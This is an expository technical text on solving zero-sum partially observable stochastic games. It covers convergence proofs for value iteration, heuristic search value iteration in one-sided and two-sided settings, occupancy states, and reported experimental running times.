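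*Partially Observable Discrete-Time Discounted Markov Games with General Utility* (Bhabak and Saha, 2022) applies Fan's theorem to games in which player 1 maximises the expected utility of the total discounted reward. Both players see all past actions and one part of the state, but neither sees the other part. If the utility is concave, for example, a further reward of 1 adds less utility when the total is already large. The value of the remaining stages then depends on the reward so far, which the players may not know because it can depend on the hidden part of the state.

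Bhabak and Saha therefore replace the belief with a joint distribution over the hidden part of the state and the accumulated reward, and also track the visible part of the state and the current discount. As in a hidden stochastic game, the update requires only the actions played, so the stage payoff is linear in each player's distribution over actions. Unlike in a matrix game, the players may have infinitely many actions, but the action sets are compact, so Fan's theorem gives both players optimal distributions in every situation. A measurable selection theorem then combines these into a rule for the whole game with well-defined expected payoffs. Bhabak and Saha thus prove that the game has a value over any finite number of stages, and over infinitely many when the utility is concave or convex.

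## Does repeating the stage game give the value of the whole game?

If the game is discounted, value iteration converges to the value of the whole one-sided POSG from any convex, continuous starting estimate. The minimax theorems show only that each stage game has a value given the current estimate $V$, which may be inaccurate. The proof must also show that the infinite game has a value and that repeated updates approach it.

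### Cutting the game short

The infinite game has a value because discounting makes its distant stages almost irrelevant. Horák proves this without using stage games. If play stops after $n$ stages, each player has finitely many deterministic plans, because there are finitely many states, actions and observations. The $n$-stage game is therefore one large matrix game, and by von Neumann's theorem it has a value, $v_n$. By Kuhn's theorem, each player's optimal mixture of plans has an equivalent behavioural strategy.

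Let $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest rewards that a single stage can give. In the infinite game, player 1 can follow an optimal $n$-stage strategy and then act arbitrarily. The first $n$ stages are worth at least $v_n$ on average, and the rest are worth at least

$$\gamma^n r_{\min}+\gamma^{n+1}r_{\min}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^n r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Player 2 can limit player 1's payoff in the same way, so

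$$v_n+\frac{\gamma^n r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\text{lower value}\;\le\;\text{upper value}\;\le\;v_n+\frac{\gamma^n r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The two ends differ by $\gamma^n(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The lower and upper values of the infinite game do not depend on $n$, so they must be equal.

This argument does not depend on player 2 seeing the state, so it also covers discounted games in which both players have private information. It does need discounting, because otherwise the stages after the cut could matter as much as those before it.

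In principle, truncation can also be used to compute the value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the upper and lower bounds on the value are $20\times0.9^n$ apart, which is less than 0.1 after 51 stages. But a player with two actions and two observations can have about $10^{30}$ private histories by the start of stage 51. By Horák's comparison, 24 stages already give such a player about as many histories as heads-up limit Texas hold'em has decision points, which is around $10^{14}$. Solving that poker game took 900 core-years. Value iteration avoids listing histories by working with beliefs.

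### Convexity survives every update

We can repeat the update only if $HV$ is also convex and continuous, since otherwise the next stage game might have no value. $HV$ is convex because it is the supremum of all the value compositions player 1 can form, each of which is an alpha-vector.

$HV$ is also continuous. A convex function on the set of beliefs can be discontinuous only by jumping up at the edge, where some state has probability zero. $HV$ can't jump up there because, for any $\epsilon > 0$ and any belief on the edge, some value composition comes within $\epsilon$ of $HV$. That composition is linear, so it stays almost as high at nearby beliefs, and $HV$ is at least as high as the composition at every belief.

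The exact value function $V^*$ is convex for a similar reason. Player 2 sees the starting state, so the value that a player 1 strategy guarantees at a belief is the average of the values it guarantees from each state. Each strategy's guarantee is therefore an alpha-vector, and $V^*$ is the supremum of these vectors.

The same vectors limit how steeply $V^*$ can change with the belief. Every payoff in the game lies between $L=r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ and $U=r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so every guarantee does too. Moving a total probability $m$ from some states to others therefore changes each guarantee, and so $V^*$, by at most $m(U-L)$. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, $U-L$ is 20, so raising the probability of state A from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the value by at most 2.

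### Each update shrinks the error

$H$ is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. If two convex, continuous estimates $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $C$ at every belief, then $HV$ and $HW$ differ by at most $\gamma C$.

To prove this, take any belief $b$ and suppose that $(HV)(b)\le(HW)(b)$. If the order is the other way round, swap the names. Write $u_V$ and $u_W$ for the payoffs of the two stage games at $b$. Let $\pi_2^V$ be an optimal stage strategy for player 2 in the game with $V$, and $\pi_1^W$ an optimal one for player 1 in the game with $W$. Then

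$$u_V(\pi_1^W,\pi_2^V)\;\le\;(HV)(b)\;\le\;(HW)(b)\;\le\;u_W(\pi_1^W,\pi_2^V).$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi_2^V$ keeps player 1 to $(HV)(b)$ or less, whatever player 1 does. The last holds because $\pi_1^W$ guarantees player 1 at least $(HW)(b)$, whatever player 2 does. The two ends use the same pair of stage strategies, so their immediate rewards are equal and they lead to the same next beliefs with the same probabilities. The only difference is how $V$ and $W$ value those beliefs:

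$$(HW)(b)-(HV)(b)\;\le\;\gamma\sum_{a_1,o}\Pr[a_1,o]\,\big(W(\tau)-V(\tau)\big)\;\le\;\gamma C,$$

where $\tau$ is the belief after $a_1$ and $o$ when player 2 uses $\pi_2^V$.

The proof needs each stage game to have a value because its first inequality requires $(HV)(b)$ to be a min-max value and its last requires $(HW)(b)$ to be a max-min value. With the non-convex tent from the earlier example, the min-max value is 1 and the max-min value is 0. Updating one copy of the tent by max-min and an identical copy by min-max would therefore turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1.

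If an algorithm always used max-min, or always used min-max, the earlier argument about approximate value functions would be enough, and it does not require convexity. But the longer proof gives a stronger result, because $V$ and $W$ only have to be close at the beliefs that $\pi_1^W$ and $\pi_2^V$ can lead to. An algorithm can therefore improve its estimate at one belief by working on a few others.

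### The exact value function is the fixed point

Iterating a contraction could still converge to a function other than $V^*$, so the proof must also show that $V^*=HV^*$. Let $\Gamma$ contain the alpha-vectors that player 1's strategies guarantee, together with all their weighted averages. This set is convex and represents $V^*$, and $HV^*$ does not depend on which convex set is used to represent $V^*$.

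First, $V^*$ is at most $HV^*$. Any strategy of player 1 consists of a stage strategy $\pi_1$ and a continuation strategy for each action and observation. Player 2 can choose the best reply to each continuation, so the whole strategy guarantees exactly the value composition of $\pi_1$ and the continuations' alpha-vectors. $HV^*$ is the supremum of all such compositions, so no strategy guarantees more than $HV^*$.

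Second, $HV^*$ is at most $V^*$. A value composition may use a weighted average of several strategies' vectors as a continuation. As in the discussion of Fan's theorem, player 1 can guarantee at least this average by secretly drawing one of the strategies. So for every value composition, player 1 has a strategy that guarantees it.

Convergence now follows directly. Since $H$ leaves $V^*$ unchanged, each update multiplies the largest distance from $V^*$ by at most $\gamma$:

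$$\max_b|V_n(b)-V^*(b)|\;\le\;\gamma^n\max_b|V_0(b)-V^*(b)|.$$

$V^*$ is the only convex, continuous fixed point, because an update would have to both shrink the distance between two different fixed points and leave it unchanged. If value iteration starts from $V_0=0$, its estimate after $n$ updates is the value $v_n$ of the $n$-stage game, by the same reasoning with fewer stages left each time. Value iteration thus computes the values in the truncation argument without listing either player's plans.

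### How many updates are enough

With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, every discounted total lies between −10 and 10, so any starting estimate in that range is wrong by at most 20.

| Updates | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 6.97 |
| 20 | 2.43 |
| 30 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.103 |
| 51 | 0.093 |

From the worst starting estimate, the error is below 0.1 after 51 updates. Starting from 0 halves the initial error and reduces this number to 44. Weaker discounting has a much larger effect, because the error shrinks more slowly and the range of possible totals is wider. Reaching the same precision from the worst starting estimate takes 117 updates when $\gamma=0.95$ and 757 when $\gamma=0.99$.

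The error can also shrink faster than the bound. In the earlier pursuit game on three vertices, the pursuer catches the evader with probability 1/3 in each round if each side can always reach any vertex. The evader's earlier position doesn't matter, so the value function is a single number $v$. With no limit on the number of rounds, its update is

$$v\;\leftarrow\;\gamma\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac23v\right).$$

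With $\gamma=0.9$, the estimates are 0, 0.3, 0.48, 0.588, 0.653, ..., approaching 0.75. Each iteration multiplies the error by 0.6 instead of 0.9, because one round in three ends the game.

### Why exact updates are too expensive

The update can be computed exactly when $V$ is a maximum of finitely many alpha-vectors, because $HV$ then has the same form. In player 1's linear program, the belief appears only in the objective, so the feasible region is the same at every belief. This region has finitely many corners, and at each belief at least one of them is optimal. Each corner gives one value composition, so $HV$ is the maximum of these compositions.

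Exact iteration is difficult because there are so many corners. They include all the combinations of actions and existing vectors that make exact updates in a POMDP so slow, as well as corners at which player 1 randomises, such as guessing heads with probability 1/3 in matching pennies with unequal prizes. An algorithm can build the set of vectors gradually and stop when it has enough, but Horák still expects exact iteration to work only for very small games.

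### Heuristic search value iteration

Most beliefs never arise in good play from a given starting belief, so computing the value at every belief is wasteful. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Smith and Simmons introduced for POMDPs in 2004, concentrates on the beliefs that matter for the starting belief. Horák and colleagues adapted it to one-sided POSGs.

HSVI keeps a lower and an upper bound on $V^*$ and stops when they are close enough at the starting belief. The lower bound is a maximum of alpha-vectors, the first of which gives what player 1 guarantees by playing uniformly at random at every stage. The upper bound is the lower convex hull of a set of points, each giving a belief and a number that $V^*$ cannot exceed there. The first points come from a game that is easier for player 1, who sees everything player 2 sees. This is a stochastic game of Shapley's kind, so ordinary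 value iteration can solve it.

HSVI then runs a series of trials from the starting belief. At each belief that a trial visits, it does the following:

1. It solves two stage games, one with the lower bound as $V$ and one with the upper bound.
2. It adds the best value composition from the first game to the lower bound as a new alpha-vector, and the value of the second game to the upper bound as a new point.
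3. It looks at the beliefs that could follow and moves to the one that contributes most to the remaining error, taking into account both the gap between the bounds and the probability of getting there.

A trial ends when the gap is small enough at every belief that could follow. HSVI then updates the visited beliefs again in reverse order, which carries the improvements back to the start.

The updates never move a bound past $V^*$, because raising the estimate $V$ never lowers the value of a stage game. If $V \le V^*$, then $HV \le HV^* = V^*$. The same argument works for the upper bound.

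In step 3, HSVI assumes that each player plays optimally for the bound that favors them, which is the upper bound for player 1 and the lower bound for player 2. This is the same pair of strategies as in the contraction proof, with the upper bound as $W$ and the lower bound as $V$. If the gap is at most $g$ at every belief that this pair can reach next, an update reduces the gap at the current belief to at most $\gamma g$. The update uses player 1's linear program for the lower bound and a version of player 2's for the upper bound, so it relies on max-min and min-max being equal.

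### Why the search stops

Each update multiplies the gap from the next stage by $\gamma$, so HSVI can allow larger gaps deeper in the game. For a target gap of $\varepsilon$ in a POMDP, a gap of $\varepsilon/\gamma^t$ is acceptable after $t$ stages. A game needs a stricter rule because the next belief depends on player 2's strategy. That strategy can shift slightly as the bounds improve, so trials could keep reaching new beliefs very close to old ones.

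Horák and colleagues solve this by making each update good enough for a whole neighbourhood of beliefs. Suppose that the neighbourhood contains every belief we can reach by moving a probability of at most $m$. Neither bound can change by more than $m(U-L)$ within it, so the gap can change by at most twice that. The acceptable gap $\rho(t)$ after $t$ stages therefore includes a safety margin:

$$\rho(0)=\varepsilon,\qquad \rho(t+1)=\frac{\rho(t)-2m(U-L)}{\gamma}.$$

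The margin has to be small enough for $\rho(t)$ to keep growing. With rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$, a target gap of 1 and $m=0.00125$, the margin is 0.05 and $\rho(t)$ is $0.5+0.5/0.9^t$. By stage 35, $\rho(t)$ exceeds 20, the largest possible gap, so every trial has ended by then.

The number of trials is also finite. When a trial ends at some belief, the update there makes the gap acceptable throughout the neighbourhood, so no later trial can end in that neighbourhood at the same depth. With two states, at most 800 trials can end at each depth in this example. But the number of separate neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of states, so the proof is of little use for estimating running times in larger games.

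The neighbourhood argument also requires the upper bound to be no steeper than $V^*$ can be, and HSVI lowers it wherever it is too steep. The 2017 version by Horák and colleagues measures the straight-line distance between beliefs and allows a slope of $U-L$, but this slope is too small for games with more than four states. For example, suppose a game has six states that never change, and three always pay $r_{\max}$ while the other three always pay $r_{\min}$. Moving from an even belief over the first three to an even belief over the other three changes the value by $U-L$, but the straight-line distance is only about 0.82. Lowering the upper bound to fit the allowed slope can push it below $V^*$. Horák's thesis avoids the error by measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which gives the bound of $m(U-L)$ used here.

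### Experiments

Horák and colleagues tested HSVI on three kinds of security game with $\gamma=0.95$. They scaled the payoffs to a range of 100 and ran the algorithm until the gap at the starting belief was at most 1.

- **Pursuit and evasion:** two pursuers start in the top left of a grid with three rows and try to catch an evader who starts in the bottom right. The pursuers don't see the evader.
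- **Search:** an attacker tries to cross a graph through two zones that a defender's units patrol. The attacker leaves traces that the defender can find later, but can wait for one move to remove them.
- **Patrolling:** a defender walks around a random graph while an attacker watches and decides when and where to strike. The defender doesn't know whether an attack has begun and has three or four steps to reach the target.

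The same group later ran an improved implementation on similar games, again running until the gap was 1. The table lists the games for which both size and running time are available.

| Game | States | Transitions | 2017 time | Later time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 3 columns | 143 | 2,671 | 9 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Pursuit, 6 columns | 1,299 | 34,807 | 3.5 hours | – |
| Search, width 5, one defender in each zone | 964 | 9,633 | 3.5 hours | 640 seconds |
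| Search, width 5, two defenders in the first zone and one in the second | 4,656 | 121,239 | 27 minutes | 560 seconds |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a game is to solve. The search game with three defenders has almost five times as many states as the one with two, yet HSVI solved it faster in both sets of experiments. Horák and colleagues attribute this to coordination being harder when only one defender guards the first zone.

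In pursuit games, the running time grew exponentially with the width of the grid. The later implementation took almost three hours for seven columns. With eight columns (3,171 states), it hit the ten-hour limit with a gap of 1.245, just short of the target.

The difficulty of solving patrolling games depended heavily on how long an attack took. In 2017, HSVI solved every game with a three-step attack on graphs of up to 15 vertices in under 12 minutes. This was generally faster than the published times for a specialized patrolling algorithm. With four-step attacks, it solved only 60% of the 13-vertex games within ten hours. The later implementation solved 70% of the 17-vertex games with four-step attacks, and the average gap between the bounds in the others was 3.77. Unfinished runs are still useful because the bounds are valid whenever the algorithm stops.

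Solving the stage games and discarding unnecessary vectors and points typically took about 85% of the later implementation's running time. The stage games for the upper bound were the slowest part, usually taking 30–50% of the total. In pursuit games, HSVI ran about ten times faster with better starting bounds, obtained by solving easier games more precisely, until their values changed by less than 0.025 per iteration instead of 1.

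## What changes when both players have private information?

When both players have private information, value iteration can run on occupancy states but no longer on beliefs about the state. An occupancy state is a joint probability distribution over everything the two players may have seen and done. The stage game at an occupancy state also has equal max-min and min-max values, provided the values of the later stages are exact.

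In these games, each player $i$ receives a private observation $z_i$ after every stage. Actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$ lead to observations $z_1$ and $z_2$ and a new state $s'$ with probability $T(z_1,z_2,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$. Neither player sees the other's actions or observations. Player $i$'s private history $h_i$ lists their own actions and observations so far.

### Why a belief over states is not enough

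In a one-sided POSG, player 1 knows that player 2 has full information. When both players have private information, the game can have different values for the same belief about the state. Suppose the state is equally likely to be A or B, player 1 has not seen it, and one stage remains. Player 2 guesses the state, and player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The game is worth −1 to player 1 if player 2 has already seen the state and 0 if not, although player 1 assigns probability 0.5 to each state in both cases.

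Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, rule out two other candidates. One player's private history is not enough, because the next reward also depends on the opponent's strategy. The pair of private histories does predict what follows, but neither player knows both histories. A player has to use the same action probabilities in all pairs they cannot tell apart, so the players cannot treat each pair as a separate game.

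The strategies both players have used so far contain enough information for value iteration, and the occupancy state summarises them in a form it can use.

### The occupancy state and its update

The occupancy state $\sigma(s,h_1,h_2)$ is the probability that the state is $s$ and the private histories are $h_1$ and $h_2$, given how both players have randomised up to now. At each stage, player $i$ uses a decision rule $\beta_i$, which gives a distribution over actions for each private history. The next occupancy state, $\tau(\sigma,\beta_1,\beta_2)$, assigns to the new state $s'$ and the longer histories $(h_1,a_1,z_1)$ and $(h_2,a_2,z_2)$ the probability

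$$\beta_1(a_1\mid h_1)\,\beta_2(a_2\mid h_2)\sum_s\sigma(s,h_1,h_2)\,T(z_1,z_2,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2).$$

Unlike Bayes' rule, this formula has no denominator, because nobody observes anything at this level. The update keeps every possible outcome with its probability, so a given pair of decision rules always leads to the same next occupancy state. *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* (Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) describes the occupancy state as the belief of a planner who prepares both players' strategies before the game and never learns what happens in it. The concept comes from research on teams whose members cooperate but cannot communicate.

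A version of the tiger problem in Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023), *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, shows what an occupancy state contains. A tiger is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. If both players listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Assuming their errors are independent, the occupancy state after one stage of listening is as follows.

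| Player 1 hears | Player 2 hears | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.361 | 0.011 |
| Left | Right | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Right | Left | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Right | Right | 0.011 | 0.361 |

If player 1 hears the tiger on the left, they can read from the first two rows that the tiger is there with probability 0.85 and that player 2 also heard it there with probability 0.745. What each player thinks the other thinks, at every further level, also follows from the table, so there is no infinite regress to write down.

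These numbers assume that player 1 knows player 2's decision rule. If player 2 listens only half the time and otherwise opens a door, player 1's belief after hearing left is only 0.675, because opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door and makes both players' observations uninformative. Players who want to deceive each other will not announce their decision rules, so neither can compute the occupancy state during play. It is used to calculate the game's value in advance.

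The problem grows quickly with the number of stages. If each player has two possible actions and two possible observations per stage, each has 1,024 possible private histories after five stages, so there are more than a million pairs of histories.

### Information that both players share

Shared information can make the occupancy state much smaller. In poker, for example, the cards are private but the bets are public. Each public event starts a separate subgame, as each action-observation pair does in a one-sided POSG. Buffet and colleagues point out that the planner's problem then has random transitions again, because the planner can prepare a different continuation for each public event.

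Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed this common-information approach for cooperating teams in 2013. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, list a 2019 paper by Kartik and Nayyar among the works that extended such methods to zero-sum games. Also in 2019, Horák and Bošanský studied games in which each player has a private state and both players see the same public observations of the two states. Each player's belief about the other's private state is then common knowledge, so a pair of beliefs can replace the occupancy state.

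| What the players see | What value iteration can run on |
|---|---|
| Both see the state | The state |
| Both see all actions and observations, but not the state | One shared belief |
| Player 2 sees everything | Player 1's belief |
| Each sees their own private state, and the observations are public | One belief about each player's private state |
| No restriction | The occupancy state |

### Averaging two good strategies can give a bad one

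An occupancy state has a well-defined value only if the game starting there has equal max-min and min-max values. Von Neumann's theorem does not apply directly to behavioural strategies, because the payoff of a game with several stages is not linear in them.

Delage and colleagues demonstrate this with a single-player problem. The player starts at 0 and moves twice, adding or subtracting 1 each time without observing anything. The reward is 1 for ending at +2 or −2 and 0 otherwise. "Always add" and "always subtract" each earn 1. Averaging the two strategies at each decision means adding or subtracting with equal probability both times. The player then ends at +2 or −2 with probability 0.25 each, so the expected reward is only 0.5.

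If the player adds with probability $p$ at the first move and $q$ at the second, the expected reward is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

This is linear in $p$ for fixed $q$ and in $q$ for fixed $p$, but not in both together. When $p=q$, it becomes $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is convex with its minimum at $p=1/2$. This curve therefore fails the condition in von Neumann's theorem that the maximising player's payoff be concave.

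A player who tosses one coin before the game and then follows "always add" or "always subtract" earns 1 for certain. This is a mixed strategy, so its payoff is by definition the average of the two plans' payoffs. By Kuhn's theorem, some behavioural strategy has the same payoff, so limiting players to behavioural strategies does not reduce what they can earn.

### Every occupancy state has a value

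Delage and colleagues therefore prove the minimax equality for mixed strategies and then translate it back. Mixed strategies cover the whole game from its first stage, but an occupancy state in the middle of the game already fixes how the players have behaved so far. The proof therefore uses only mixed strategies compatible with that state, meaning those that reproduce the earlier behaviour.

In the example with two moves, suppose the player has made the first move by choosing between the two directions with equal probability. A mixed strategy gives a probability to each of four plans, which we can write as $++$, $+-$, $-+$ and $--$. The compatible ones satisfy

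$$\mu(++)+\mu(+-)=\tfrac12,\qquad \mu(-+)+\mu(--)=\tfrac12.$$

The average of two compatible mixed strategies satisfies the same equations, so the compatible set is convex. The expected reward, $\mu(++)+\mu(--)$, is linear in $\mu$ and reaches 1 when the player always repeats the first move.

The general proof has three steps:

1. By Kuhn's theorem, which Delage and colleagues extend to games starting at an occupancy state, the max-min value over behavioural strategies equals the max-min value over compatible mixed strategies.
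2. The payoff is linear in each player's mixed strategy and both sets are compact and convex, so von Neumann's theorem makes this equal to the min-max value over compatible mixed strategies.
3. Kuhn's theorem converts the min-max value back to behavioural strategies.

We can also treat the past as a deal of cards. Chance draws a state and a pair of private histories from $\sigma$ and shows each player their own history, and the players then play the remaining stages. This is a finite game with perfect recall, so it has a value, which we call $V^*(\sigma)$.

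### The stage game has the same value

The Bellman equation for these games states that $V^*(\sigma)$ is the value of a one-stage game with payoff

$$Q^*(\beta_1,\beta_2)=R(\sigma,\beta_1,\beta_2)+\gamma V^*\big(\tau(\sigma,\beta_1,\beta_2)\big),$$

where $R(\sigma,\beta_1,\beta_2)$ is the expected reward at this stage. Buffet and colleagues, and later Delage and colleagues, prove it by splitting each player's strategy into a decision rule for now and a continuation for later, and then rearranging the maxima and minima. The proof below uses the same ingredients in a shorter form.

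Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the players' behavioural strategies for all the stages after this one, and let $J$ be player 1's expected total from $\sigma$ when the players use $\beta_1$ followed by $c_1$ and $\beta_2$ followed by $c_2$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\beta_1}\max_{c_1}\min_{\beta_2}\min_{c_2}J
&\le\max_{\beta_1}\min_{\beta_2}\Big[\max_{c_1}\min_{c_2}J\Big]\\
&\le\min_{\beta_2}\max_{\beta_1}\Big[\min_{c_2}\max_{c_1}J\Big]\\
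&\le\min_{\beta_2}\min_{c_2}\max_{\beta_1}\max_{c_1}J.
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because player 1 chooses the continuation $c_1$ before seeing $\beta_2$ on the left but after seeing it on the right, and extra information cannot hurt player 1. Similarly, the last inequality holds because player 2 must choose $c_2$ without knowing $\beta_1$ in the final expression, which cannot lower the payoff.

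In the middle inequality, fixing both decision rules also fixes the next occupancy state. That state has a value, so the two expressions in brackets both equal $Q^*(\beta_1,\beta_2)$. The inequality therefore reduces to the fact that the max-min value of $Q^*$ is at most its min-max value, which is true of any game.

The first expression in the chain is the max-min value of the whole game from $\sigma$, and the last is its min-max value. Both equal $V^*(\sigma)$, so every expression between them does too. The stage game therefore has a value, which is $V^*(\sigma)$.

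In the bracketed expressions, the players choose their continuations as if both knew the next occupancy state, although neither does. As in the one-sided stage game, this assumption does not change the value.

When the game has finitely many stages, value iteration computes $V^*$ by working backwards from the last stage. An infinite-horizon discounted game also satisfies the chain, with suprema and infima in place of maxima and minima, because the truncation argument shows that every occupancy state has a value. But truncation is as impractical for computing the value here as in one-sided games, because there are too many private histories.

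### Only the exact value function is safe

In a one-sided POSG, the stage game has a value for every convex, continuous estimate $V$, whether or not $V$ is accurate. The argument with ordered maxima and minima is weaker because it relies on $V^*$ being the value of a real game whose strategies can be combined with the current stage's decision rules. If we replace $V^*$ with an arbitrary estimate, the two ends of the chain are no longer related to the stage game, and the max-min and min-max values can differ. The tent-shaped continuation from the one-sided case is an example, since one-sided games are a special case.

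If the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of $V^*$ everywhere, the gap is still at most $2\gamma\epsilon$, by the same reasoning as for approximate value functions in one-sided games. This bound is of little use for an algorithm that starts with a poor estimate. Such an algorithm requires more information about the shape of $V^*$.

### Concave for one player and convex for the other

Auke Wiggers, Frans Oliehoek and Diederik Roijers found such a shape in 2016. Split the occupancy state into a marginal part, the probability $m_1(h_1)$ of each private history of player 1, and a conditional part, which gives the probability of each of player 2's histories given $h_1$. Suppose player 2 has fixed a strategy for the remaining stages. Player 1 can work out the best reply separately for each private history, and the conditional part is all that player 1 needs for this. If the best reply after $h_1$ is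 worth $\nu(h_1)$, the total is

$$\sum_{h_1}m_1(h_1)\,\nu(h_1),$$

which is linear in $m_1$. Player 2 picks the strategy that makes this sum smallest, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. So $V^*$ is concave in player 1's marginal when the conditional part stays fixed. By the same argument with the players exchanged, it is convex in player 2's marginal when the probabilities of player 1's histories given player 2's stay fixed.

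A small game shows both shapes. Each player has a private bit, and the two bits are independent. Player 1's bit is 1 with probability $p$ and player 2's is 1 with probability $q$. In the only stage, each player guesses the other's bit, and a correct guess wins 1 from the opponent. The value is

$$\max(q,1-q)-\max(p,1-p).$$

This is a V in $q$ and an upside-down V in $p$, so each player does best when their own bit is hard to guess. The convexity in one-sided games has the same cause, since the belief there is a distribution over something only player 2 knows.

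This structure also gives a second proof that the exact stage game has a value. When player 2's decision rule and continuation are fixed, player 1 reaches the private history $(h_1,a_1,z_1)$ with a probability proportional to $\beta_1(a_1\mid h_1)$. Player 1's best reply from then on does not depend on $\beta_1$, because player 1 knows which action they took. The payoff is therefore linear in $\beta_1$, and minimising over player 2's continuations makes it concave. Similarly, $Q^*$ is convex in $\beta_2$. It is also continuous, so the convex-concave version of von Neumann's theorem applies. Buffet and colleagues had suspected that $Q^*$ might not have this shape, and called the stage game an "abnormal-form game" for that reason.

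The second proof works for any continuous estimate that has the same concave and convex shapes as $V^*$. In practice, it is difficult to build such an estimate from a limited number of calculations.

### Why the stage game is hard to compute

The concave-convex property relates the values of occupancy states only when they share the same conditional part. When player 2 changes their decision rule, the conditional part usually changes too, and a linear function computed for the old conditional part then gives no information about the new one. Cunha and colleagues note that the property does not by itself carry values over from one occupancy state to another.

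Delage and colleagues fill this gap with a limit on how quickly $V^*$ can change. If two occupancy states differ by $d$, the sum of the absolute differences in probability, then their values differ by at most

$$\tfrac12\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,d,$$

with one term in the first bracket for each remaining stage. With four stages left, no discounting and rewards between −1 and 1, a difference of 0.1 in probability can change the value by up to 0.4. This works everywhere, but bounds built from it are loose and generally have the wrong shape for a minimax theorem.

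The other difficulty is the number of decision rules. A deterministic decision rule picks an action for every private history. A player with two actions and two observations per stage has 64 possible histories after three stages, and therefore $2^{64}$ deterministic decision rules, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$. In a one-sided POSG, player 2's linear program avoids similar growth by choosing probabilities separately for each state. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2024), in *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs*, point out that a linear program built on the bounds of Delage and colleagues would need a constraint for each of the opponent's deterministic decision rules.

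### Heuristic search with two-sided information

Delage and colleagues avoid listing all these decision rules by keeping only strategies that the search has already found. To compute an upper bound, they let player 1 choose the best decision rule against a finite list of player 2's strategies. Player 2 might have a better reply that is not on the list, so the result is optimistic for player 1. Each listed strategy sets a limit on player 1's payoff that is linear in player 1's decision rule, so the stage problem becomes a linear program. The dual of this program gives player 2 a mixture of the listed strategies. This mixture is a complete strategy for the rest of the game with a guaranteed result, whereas decision rules taken from separate stage games can be unsafe to play.

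The rest follows HSVI for one-sided games, except that there is no need to choose among several possible next beliefs during a trial, because transitions between occupancy states are deterministic. A similar safety margin ensures that the search stops after finitely many trials with an error of at most $\epsilon$.

Delage and colleagues tested this version of HSVI on five small games with two to four states and no discounting. They compared it with two methods that do not use the Bellman equation. The sequence-form linear program describes the whole game through the probabilities of each player's sequences of actions and solves it exactly. CFR+, a method known from poker, goes through the game tree repeatedly and shifts each decision towards actions that would have done better. The table gives the time each method needed to bring the error below 1% or, if it did not do so within an hour,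 the remaining gap as a percentage of the largest possible gap.

| Game | Stages | HSVI | Sequence-form program | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger | 3 | 2 minutes | 1 second | 8 seconds |
| Adversarial Tiger | 4 | 2.6% | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Competitive Tiger | 4 | 4.8% | 14 minutes | No result |
| Recycling Robot | 4 | 4.9% | 13 seconds | 1.5% |
| Recycling Robot | 5 | 10.7% | No result | No result |
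| Matching Pennies | 6 | 8 minutes | 2 seconds | 1 minute |

The sequence-form program was faster than HSVI in almost every game it could solve. HSVI did better only when the other methods ran out of time, as in Recycling Robot with five stages. That game's structure lets HSVI merge many private histories without loss. The experiments confirm that value iteration can work in general zero-sum POSGs, but not that it solves them quickly.

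### Replies worked out history by history

A better description of $V^*$ makes the stage problem much smaller. Cunha and colleagues split the occupancy state into a distribution over player 2's private histories and, for each history, a conditional distribution over the state and player 1's history. Once player 1 fixes a strategy for the remaining stages, player 2 chooses the best reply separately after each private history $h_2$. The value of this reply is a minimum of linear functions of the conditional distribution given $h_2$. At every occupancy state, the average of these minima, weighted by the probabilities of the histories, is exactly the value that player 1's strategy guarantees. $V^*$ is the maximum of these guarantees over player 1's strategies.

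In a one-sided game, player 2's history reveals the state, so a strategy's guarantee is a single number for each state. Together these numbers form an alpha-vector. Cunha and colleagues' description is the counterpart of the alpha-vector for two-sided games.

Escudie and colleagues (2024) use this description to write player 1's stage problem as a linear program with constraints for each of player 2's histories and actions, rather than for each decision rule. With two actions and 64 histories, there are 128 history-action pairs instead of $2^{64}$ rules, though the program's size is also multiplied by the number of observations and the number of stored functions. The number of histories still grows exponentially with the number of stages.

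Here, point-based value iteration (PBVI) uses the new update to improve the value function only at a sample of occupancy states. It works backwards from the last stage, adds new points to the sample and repeats. PBVI cannot use HSVI's optimistic search because the stored functions give guarantees but no upper bounds. Instead, it computes a guarantee for each player and stops when the two are close.

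The error depends on how well the sample covers the space. If every occupancy state is within a distance $\delta$ of a sampled one and no reward exceeds $c$ in absolute value, the error in a long game is at most $2c\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $c=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a very dense sample with $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 2, which is a tenth of the range of possible payoffs. This guarantee is weak, so the evidence for PBVI has to come from experiments.

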